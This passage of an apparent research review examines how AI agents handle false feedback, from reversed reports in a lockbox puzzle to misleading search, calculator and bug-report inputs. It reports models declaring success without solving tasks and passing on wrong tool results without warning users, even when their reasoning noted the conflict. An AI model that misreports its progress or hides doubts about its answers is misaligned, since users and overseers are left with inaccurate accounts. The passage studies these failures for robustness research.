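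GPT-4o succeeded in 7 of 30 trials (23.3%) when the reports were truthful. Success peaked at 20 of 30 (66.7%) with 40% reversal and was lower at 50% and 60%.

Thirty trials per level are enough to show that reversals helped. If they made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 0.16% of the time. The 40% level was the best of six, which makes a chance result more likely, but multiplying by six to correct for this still gives only about 1%. The sample is too small to show how much reversals helped or which level is best. The 95% intervals are about 12% to 41% for truthful reports and 49% to 81% at the 40% level. Zenkri and Brock fitted a parabola to the results, but a parabola always has a single turning point, so the fit is not separate evidence for a peak at 40%.

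The result is stranger than it may sound, because reports that are wrong 40% of the time contain almost no information. If a report is reversed with probability p, the most it can reveal about whether the joint moved is

1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A truthful report can provide up to one bit of information. That limit falls to 0.53 bits when 10% of reports are reversed, 0.03 at 40%, and zero at 50%. So GPT-4o did best when a report by itself provided almost no information, although the agent could recover some of what it had lost if later descriptions showed the joint's true position.

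### Loops

Zenkri and Brock noticed that the agent often repeated the same few moves. They defined a loop as any sequence of three or more actions that occurs at least twice in a trial, such as A, B, C near the start and again later. When repeated sequences overlapped, they used an optimisation method to select the non-overlapping set that covered the most actions in the trial.

With truthful reports, about 80% of trials contained a loop. That share was about 26% lower at 40% reversal and rose again at higher levels. Success was lower where loops were more common (correlation −0.69).

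The paper's explanation is that a failed move leaves the lockbox unchanged, so a truthful report gives the model nearly the same description it has just read, and nothing prompts it to try something else. A false report changes the description. This fits the earlier evidence that a model's context has to change after a failure.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because success ends a trial and leaves fewer moves in which a loop could occur. Failed trials use all their moves, so they would contain more loops even if loops did no harm. By a rough calculation, if an agent chose among four joints at random, about three-quarters of its 20-move trials would contain a loop by this definition, but only about a quarter of its 11-move trials would.

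The drop in trials with loops can't explain the whole improvement either, because their share fell by at most 26 percentage points while success rose by 43. Even if every trial that escaped a loop had changed from failure to success, at least 17 points would remain unexplained. Some of the remaining loops may have been shorter, or the false reports may have helped in another way.

### A strategy that learns from failed moves

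Truthful reports are enough to solve the puzzle efficiently. Zenkri and Brock compared o1 with a fixed strategy that Li and colleagues based on how people solve simulated lockboxes. The strategy begins by trying every joint and sorting them into free and locked. It then moves the free joints into one new arrangement after another, trying the locked joints each time. Whenever a locked joint moves or a free one gets stuck, it updates its lists and starts again from there.

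With exact descriptions, this strategy opened the physical lockbox in every trial, and it reached an 80% success rate within nine moves. Its designers built in knowledge of how lockboxes work, so its results aren't a fair test of general intelligence, but they show what an agent can achieve by using the outcomes. False reports would badly impair it. If 40% of them were reversed, all four reports in its opening survey would be correct only 13% of the time (0.6⁴).

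People don't always explore this carefully. Science of Intelligence's *When problem-solving gets physical* describes a study in which participants who could move the joints with a quick mouse click often returned to arrangements that had already failed. They did so less when each move took 2.5 seconds longer or required physical effort. Revisiting a failed state therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent can't learn from outcomes, especially when moves are quick and easy.

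### Why might false reports help?

GPT-4o may not have been using truthful outcomes to infer the mechanism. An agent that relied on them should have done worse as they became less reliable. Brock has described the lab's lockbox tests in similar terms. According to *Robotics and AI Will Never Feel the Same Again*, Science of Intelligence's report on his lecture, the models repeated actions, ignored feedback or declared success without solving anything.

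Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o drew some correct inferences from truthful reports but lost more by getting stuck in loops, which the false reports broke by varying the text. Both explanations could be partly true. In either case, the reports affected what GPT-4o did, since only the reports were changed. The result is therefore evidence that GPT-4o didn't ignore feedback completely, though it may still have read each report and failed to combine it with earlier ones.

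A good control would keep every outcome truthful but vary the text at random, for example by rewording "did not move", listing the joints in a different order or adding an unrelated word. If success rose as much as it did with reversed reports, variety alone would explain the benefit. If success stayed near 23%, the false content itself must have mattered, perhaps because an agent told that a locked joint has moved tries something new.

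Random text can make a model's answers more varied, though the effect may be small. Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, put a random word before requests such as "Name 10 popular Hollywood actors" and asked each question 100 times. The median number of different answers rose from 22 to 32 for a small Gemma model, but only from 16 to 17 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

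A comparison with random moves would also be useful. An agent that chose joints at random would open the invented lockbox above within 20 moves about 61% of the time, far more often than GPT-4o opened the simulated one with truthful reports. The simulated lockbox has a different mechanism, so the 61% figure doesn't apply to it, but the example shows how false reports could raise success just by making an agent's choices more random.

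### Wrong outcomes in other tasks

Similar experiments on other tasks have produced conflicting results about how much models use outcomes. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, showed models their earlier attempts at a task, each with a score. Reversing the scores, so that the best attempt appeared to be the worst, hardly reduced the models' improvement. In another test with six models, including GPT-5-mini, seeing earlier attempts helped in 147 combinations of model and programming problem. In only 14 of these did the model do better with true scores than with both random and reversed ones. But ties counted as evidence that scores didn't matter, including ties where the model always solved the problem whatever scores it saw.

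*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024) found nearly the opposite with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Reversing or removing the rewards eliminated almost all of the improvement, although the models tolerated having 10% of the rewards reversed. In *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), where models chose which genes to test next, every model did worse when the researchers hid which earlier choices had been hits.

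*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model could use outcomes and still do equally well when they are scrambled. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose chemistry and protein experiments. They changed their beliefs too much in response to new results, yet kept choosing experiments close to those already in their context. Scrambling the results leaves the same experiments in the context, so the search may hardly change. A lockbox agent could likewise respond to every report and still keep returning to its recent moves.

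### Newer models

Zenkri and Brock acknowledge that GPT-4o and o1, both from 2024, are no longer state of the art. Nobody appears to have repeated the reversal experiment on current models. The closest test, which uses only truthful feedback, is the Puzzle Box task in *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026). A simulated robot has to slide several bolts in the right order to open a lid. In some episodes a cover hides how the bolts block one another, so the agent has to learn the order by trying them.

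| Model | Success, bolts visible | Success, bolts hidden | Average decisions, visible | Average decisions, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.4% | 96.4% | 85 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.4% | 36.8% | 94 | 176 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72.2% | 60.1% | 106 | 150 |

GPT-6 Astra needed more decisions when the bolts were hidden but opened the box just as often, so it could evidently learn the order from truthful outcomes. False reports could hardly help it and could easily make it do worse. Claude Opus 5.5 did much worse with hidden bolts, and in 12 of its 26 failures it pulled a blocked bolt at least three times without changing its plan. That resembles GPT-4o's loops, though a robot can reasonably pull twice in case its grip slipped. Opus 5.5 was also close to the 200-decision limit, so some of its failures may have come from working too slowly.

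Loops were already rare in some stronger models from 2025. *TIDE* (2026) measured the share of actions in which an agent returned to an earlier state and then immediately repeated the same cycle. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, the share was 63.3% for Mistral-7B, 32.0% for Qwen3-4B, 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and zero for DeepSeek-V3.2. If reversed reports work mainly by breaking loops, they should help models like Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 very little.

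## False evidence compared with no evidence

The lockbox experiment compared false reports with true ones, so it doesn't show whether an agent does better with a misleading tool or with one that returns nothing. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the agent, prompt, available actions and step limit fixed and changing only what the tool returned.

### Lost benefit and active harm

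In the main experiment, agents answered questions by searching Wikipedia-style pages, with up to eight steps per question. In one condition, the searches returned real evidence. In another, the environment withheld the evidence, so the agent had to rely on what the model had learned in training. In the misleading condition, each search returned a paragraph from a page other than the one the agent needed.

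The no-evidence condition is necessary because a drop in score can have two causes. An agent with a misleading tool no longer gets the right information, which would also be true if the tool were switched off. The misleading information may also stop the agent from using what it knows. If T, N and M are the scores with true, no and misleading evidence,

T − M = (T − N) + (N − M)

The first term on the right is the lost benefit of the tool, and the second is the active harm. If the second term is negative, the faulty tool is still better than no tool.

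| Task and model | True | None | Misleading | Lost benefit | Active harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 | 30.7 | 11.1 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 22.5 | 17.6 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 36.2 | 2.8 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 13.1 | 49.9 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 17.1 | 56.1 |
| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 | 25.7 | 39.4 |
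| Calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 31.0 | 38.0 |

HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one page. Answers are scored by F1, which here measures the overlap in words between the agent's answer and the correct one, out of 100. In FEVER, agents judge claims against evidence, and in the calculator test they solve school maths problems. Both are scored by the percentage of correct answers.

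Misleading evidence was worse than none in every row. The active harm can't exceed the score without evidence, so it looks small for Llama on HotpotQA only because Llama scored close to zero without evidence. GPT-4o answered many of the questions correctly without evidence, and misleading evidence cut that score by about 95%. Comparing only true and misleading evidence would not have shown this difference between the two models.

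Qwen2.5-7B still scored lower with misleading evidence than with none when the true evidence always came from pages that contained the answer. It scored 54.9 with true evidence, 22.6 with none and 4.8 with misleading evidence. Asking it to write a plan first didn't change this order (47.8, 16.5 and 0.2).

### Deceived or stuck?

The misleading paragraphs on HotpotQA were ordinary paragraphs about something else, not false ones. An agent could fail because it believed they answered its question, or because it saw that they didn't and kept searching until it ran out of steps.

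GPT-4o mostly seems to have kept searching. It used an average of 7.81 of its 8 steps, so at least 81 of its 100 runs must have used all eight, since each run that stopped early would have saved at least one step. It may have judged correctly that the paragraphs were useless, but it did not give up on the search tool and answer from memory, which would have scored far better.

The FEVER scores also suggest that some agents got stuck. A random guess among FEVER's verdicts (supported, refuted or not enough information) would be right at least a third of the time, but the agents scored 11.0% and 3.1%. Irrelevant paragraphs give an agent no reason to prefer the wrong verdict, so the agents probably often gave no verdict or replied that they didn't have enough information, which would be reasonable given what they had read. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues,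 2026) found that resisting false content and escaping from loops are separate abilities, so an agent that is good at one may be bad at the other.

More relevant paragraphs lowered the score nearly as much. In a variant, Qwen2.5-7B could find only the distractor pages that come with each HotpotQA question, which cover related topics but aren't among the pages that support the answer. It scored 9.5, compared with 22.3 with no evidence.

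The calculator test is the best evidence that agents accept false results, because its results really were false. The calculator shifted whole-number results by about 10%, and by at least 1, so even 2 + 3 came out wrong. Qwen2.5-7B solved 52% of the problems without the calculator but only 14% with the faulty one. The test had only 100 problems, but the gap is much too large to be chance.

### Falsehood that stops and falsehood that persists

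One wrong result did much less damage than a continuing series of them, because later evidence largely corrected the mistake. When only the first search went to a distractor page, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, compared with 44.8 when every search worked.

Zhang and colleagues also compared corrupting only the first search result with corrupting all of them. For Qwen2.5-7B, corrupting the first result alone caused a large share of the total drop in performance, and they describe the model as anchored to that result. A single wrong result hurt GPT-4o much less, and its performance collapsed only when the wrong results continued.

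Qwen's anchoring result is hard to reconcile with its score of 39.1, because in both tests only the first search returned a false result. The difference may come from the kind of wrong paragraph used, or from the anchoring test counting a run as a success only if its F1 was at least 0.6. The paper doesn't resolve this, so the evidence that a single false result misleads smaller models is weaker than the evidence that persistent false results make both models fail.

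In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) gave GPT agents plausible but wrong results on 118 data analysis tasks, which lowered their success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points. Ordinary retries helped when the wrong result appeared only once. When it came back every time, agents sometimes checked and then adopted the wrong answer anyway, possibly because the repetition looked like confirmation.

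### Warnings and second queries

Zhang and colleagues tried two simple remedies on HotpotQA, with 30%, 50% or 70% of the search results corrupted. The first added a warning to the prompt that the tool might be unreliable. The second added a check to the environment that ran each query twice and passed the result on if the two versions shared at least half their words. Otherwise, it told the agent there were no results.

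| Change in F1 | 30% corrupted | 50% corrupted | 70% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, Qwen2.5-7B | +4.9 | +2.9 | +5.7 |
| Warning, Llama-3.1-8B | +3.2 | +4.6 | +1.4 |
| Second query, Qwen2.5-7B | +0.5 | +3.6 | +5.9 |
| Second query, Llama-3.1-8B | −1.7 | −3.3 | −4.8 |

With Qwen, the check let no corrupted results through, so missed errors don't explain its small benefit. The benefit was small partly because the check also rejected true results. If a share p of results is corrupted at random, both queries return true results with probability (1 − p)², which is 49%, 25% and 9% at 30%, 50% and 70% corruption. The check accepted 51%, 23% and 8%. At 50% corruption, half of all results would have been true without the check, but the agent received only about a quarter of all results with it.

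After a rejection, the agent needs something else to rely on. Llama scored only 2.9 without evidence, which would explain why the check hurt its performance. On the 73 questions Qwen could answer when asked directly, the check raised success by 27 points at 70% corruption, but it made no detectable difference on the other 227.

A second query wouldn't have exposed the faulty calculator either, because it gave the same wrong value whenever the agent repeated an expression.

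Agents can check tool output and still accept nearly all correct results. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), agents running on Haiku and Sonnet models wrongly rejected correct tool output on 3.2% of maths problems (1 in 31) when they had to reflect on it, and never when checking was optional.

### Did the agents suspect the tool?

Zhang and colleagues' agents mostly didn't rely on their tool less as bad results accumulated, as an agent that suspects its tool is at fault should. Yet the first result often contained a clue. A simple statistical model could predict failure from surface features of the first step, such as how many words the title of the returned page shared with the query. For Qwen2.5-7B, it ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 80% of the time, and 75% when the obviously irrelevant paragraphs were left out.

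Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to fail in runs where it hedged more in the first step. It may hedge more on hard questions, but hedging evidently didn't lead it to discount the evidence enough.

Some of the drop may instead come from the prompt. If it told the agents to answer from the evidence, an agent that refused to answer from memory was following instructions. The paper doesn't give the wording. GPT-4o did answer from memory under the same prompt when it had no evidence, but an instruction to use the evidence may matter only when there is some. The small gains from the warning suggest that wording alone doesn't explain the problem, though the original instruction may have stayed in place when the warning was added. A better test would keep the misleading results and tell the agent that it may ignore them and answer from memory.

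### Newer models

GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 all date from 2024. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested newer models by rewriting real web search results to give a wrong answer. For the 14 models in the main study, they measured how often the agent repeated the wrong answer on questions it could answer correctly without a tool. This override rate, the share of those questions on which the false results replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, averaged 56.4% when the wrong answer was plausible.

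They also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on some of the questions and found override rates of 33% to 40%. These models are older than the GPT-6 models in Xu and Wu's experiment, but the problem clearly persisted after GPT-4o.

The average override rate was above 50% even for facts that never change. Relying on a search result over memory is often sensible, but more so for facts that can change. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, and several changed their answer to Albert II after receiving the altered results.

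With a faulty code executor, override rates ranged from 4.7% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.2% for GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems without any tool, so it could usually work out the correct answer itself.

Two Qwen models sometimes reported the executor's wrong number even when their reasoning mentioned a conflict or the correct value. They adopted the wrong number in 19% and 39% of runs. In those runs, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time and the correct value 64% to 73% of the time. Across models, only 4.2% of final answers that repeated a wrong search or executor result warned the user.

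How the result was delivered also mattered, as it did for Woo and colleagues' errors. Six models adopted a wrong executor result 40.2% of the time when it came from a tool call, but 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same output. The two setups also differed in whether the model had a tool to call, so the message's role may not fully explain the difference. For search results, the rates were nearly the same (75.4% and 77.4%).

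A prompt to verify conflicting results with more tool calls lowered adoption from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for the executor, and accuracy hardly fell when the results were correct. These improvements are about as modest as those in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

Agents can also miss errors because they lack the skill to check for them. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), none of the eleven models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, challenged a tool's spatially impossible verdict. *AgentAbstain* attributes this to weak spatial reasoning as well as trust in the tool.

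### A false diagnosis in a bug report

Search results and calculator outputs describe the world, while an error message describes the result of the agent's own action, so the agent can often test the message by acting again. False error messages can still be compared with no evidence, using a bare failure notice as the middle condition. By that standard, Xu and Wu's terminal command was harmful, because agents recovered less often with it than after the bare notice. With error messages, as with other tool outputs, rejecting false evidence helps only if the agent has something better to try.

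The closest example of a falsified cause is in *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The example was inspired by real bug reports in which users guess the cause wrongly. One user reported that a scoring function in a Python library gave wrong averages whenever the list of labels included label 0, but the function actually ignored the list altogether. The agent accepted the user's explanation and wrote a special case for label 0, which left the real fault in place.

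To test this, the researchers chose bugs that at least three of five models had already solved. OpenAI's o4-mini read the correct fix for each bug and wrote a plausible but wrong diagnosis of two or three sentences, which the researchers added to the bug report. GPT-4.1 then worked on the bug until it had gathered the relevant information. The researchers froze the transcript at that point and asked each model for its next thought and action. An o4-mini judge scored each response 2 if the model resisted the diagnosis or took a correct path, 1 if it partially resisted, and 0 if it accepted the diagnosis.

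| Model | Scored 0 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.1% |
| GPT-4o | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% |

A model could avoid a score of 0 without rejecting the diagnosis. If partial resistance counts for half, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score implies that it clearly resisted in only about 41% of cases.

These rates are approximate. The judge agreed with human ratings in 76% of a sample that covered the whole benchmark, and it gave 0 for a missing action as well. There was no version without the false diagnosis, so some models might have made the same mistake anyway. GPT-4.1 had read the diagnosis before it began, so its choice of files may already have misled the other models.

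*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on newer models and let them finish the task. It separated each bug report into a factual description and any suggestion by the user, then replaced the suggestion with a false one that named a wrong file, fix or cause.

| Bugs fixed | Original report | With the false suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0% | 70.8% |
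| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 64.0% |

Some original reports contained a useful suggestion, so the drop could again reflect both the loss of that suggestion and harm from the false one. When the system prompt named the false suggestion and warned against it, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash returned to within about 1% of their original scores, so the false suggestion probably caused most of their drop. Gemini 3.7 Flash recovered only a little. A general warning about misleading suggestions did almost nothing for Gemini 3.1 Pro and helped the other two only slightly.

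When agents complied with a false suggestion, they most often accepted it as fact without examining it. But they could often recover by running the code. Even when the system prompt told them always to follow the false suggestion, agents fixed 50% to 61% of the bugs, because they could see from the test results that the suggested fix hadn't worked.
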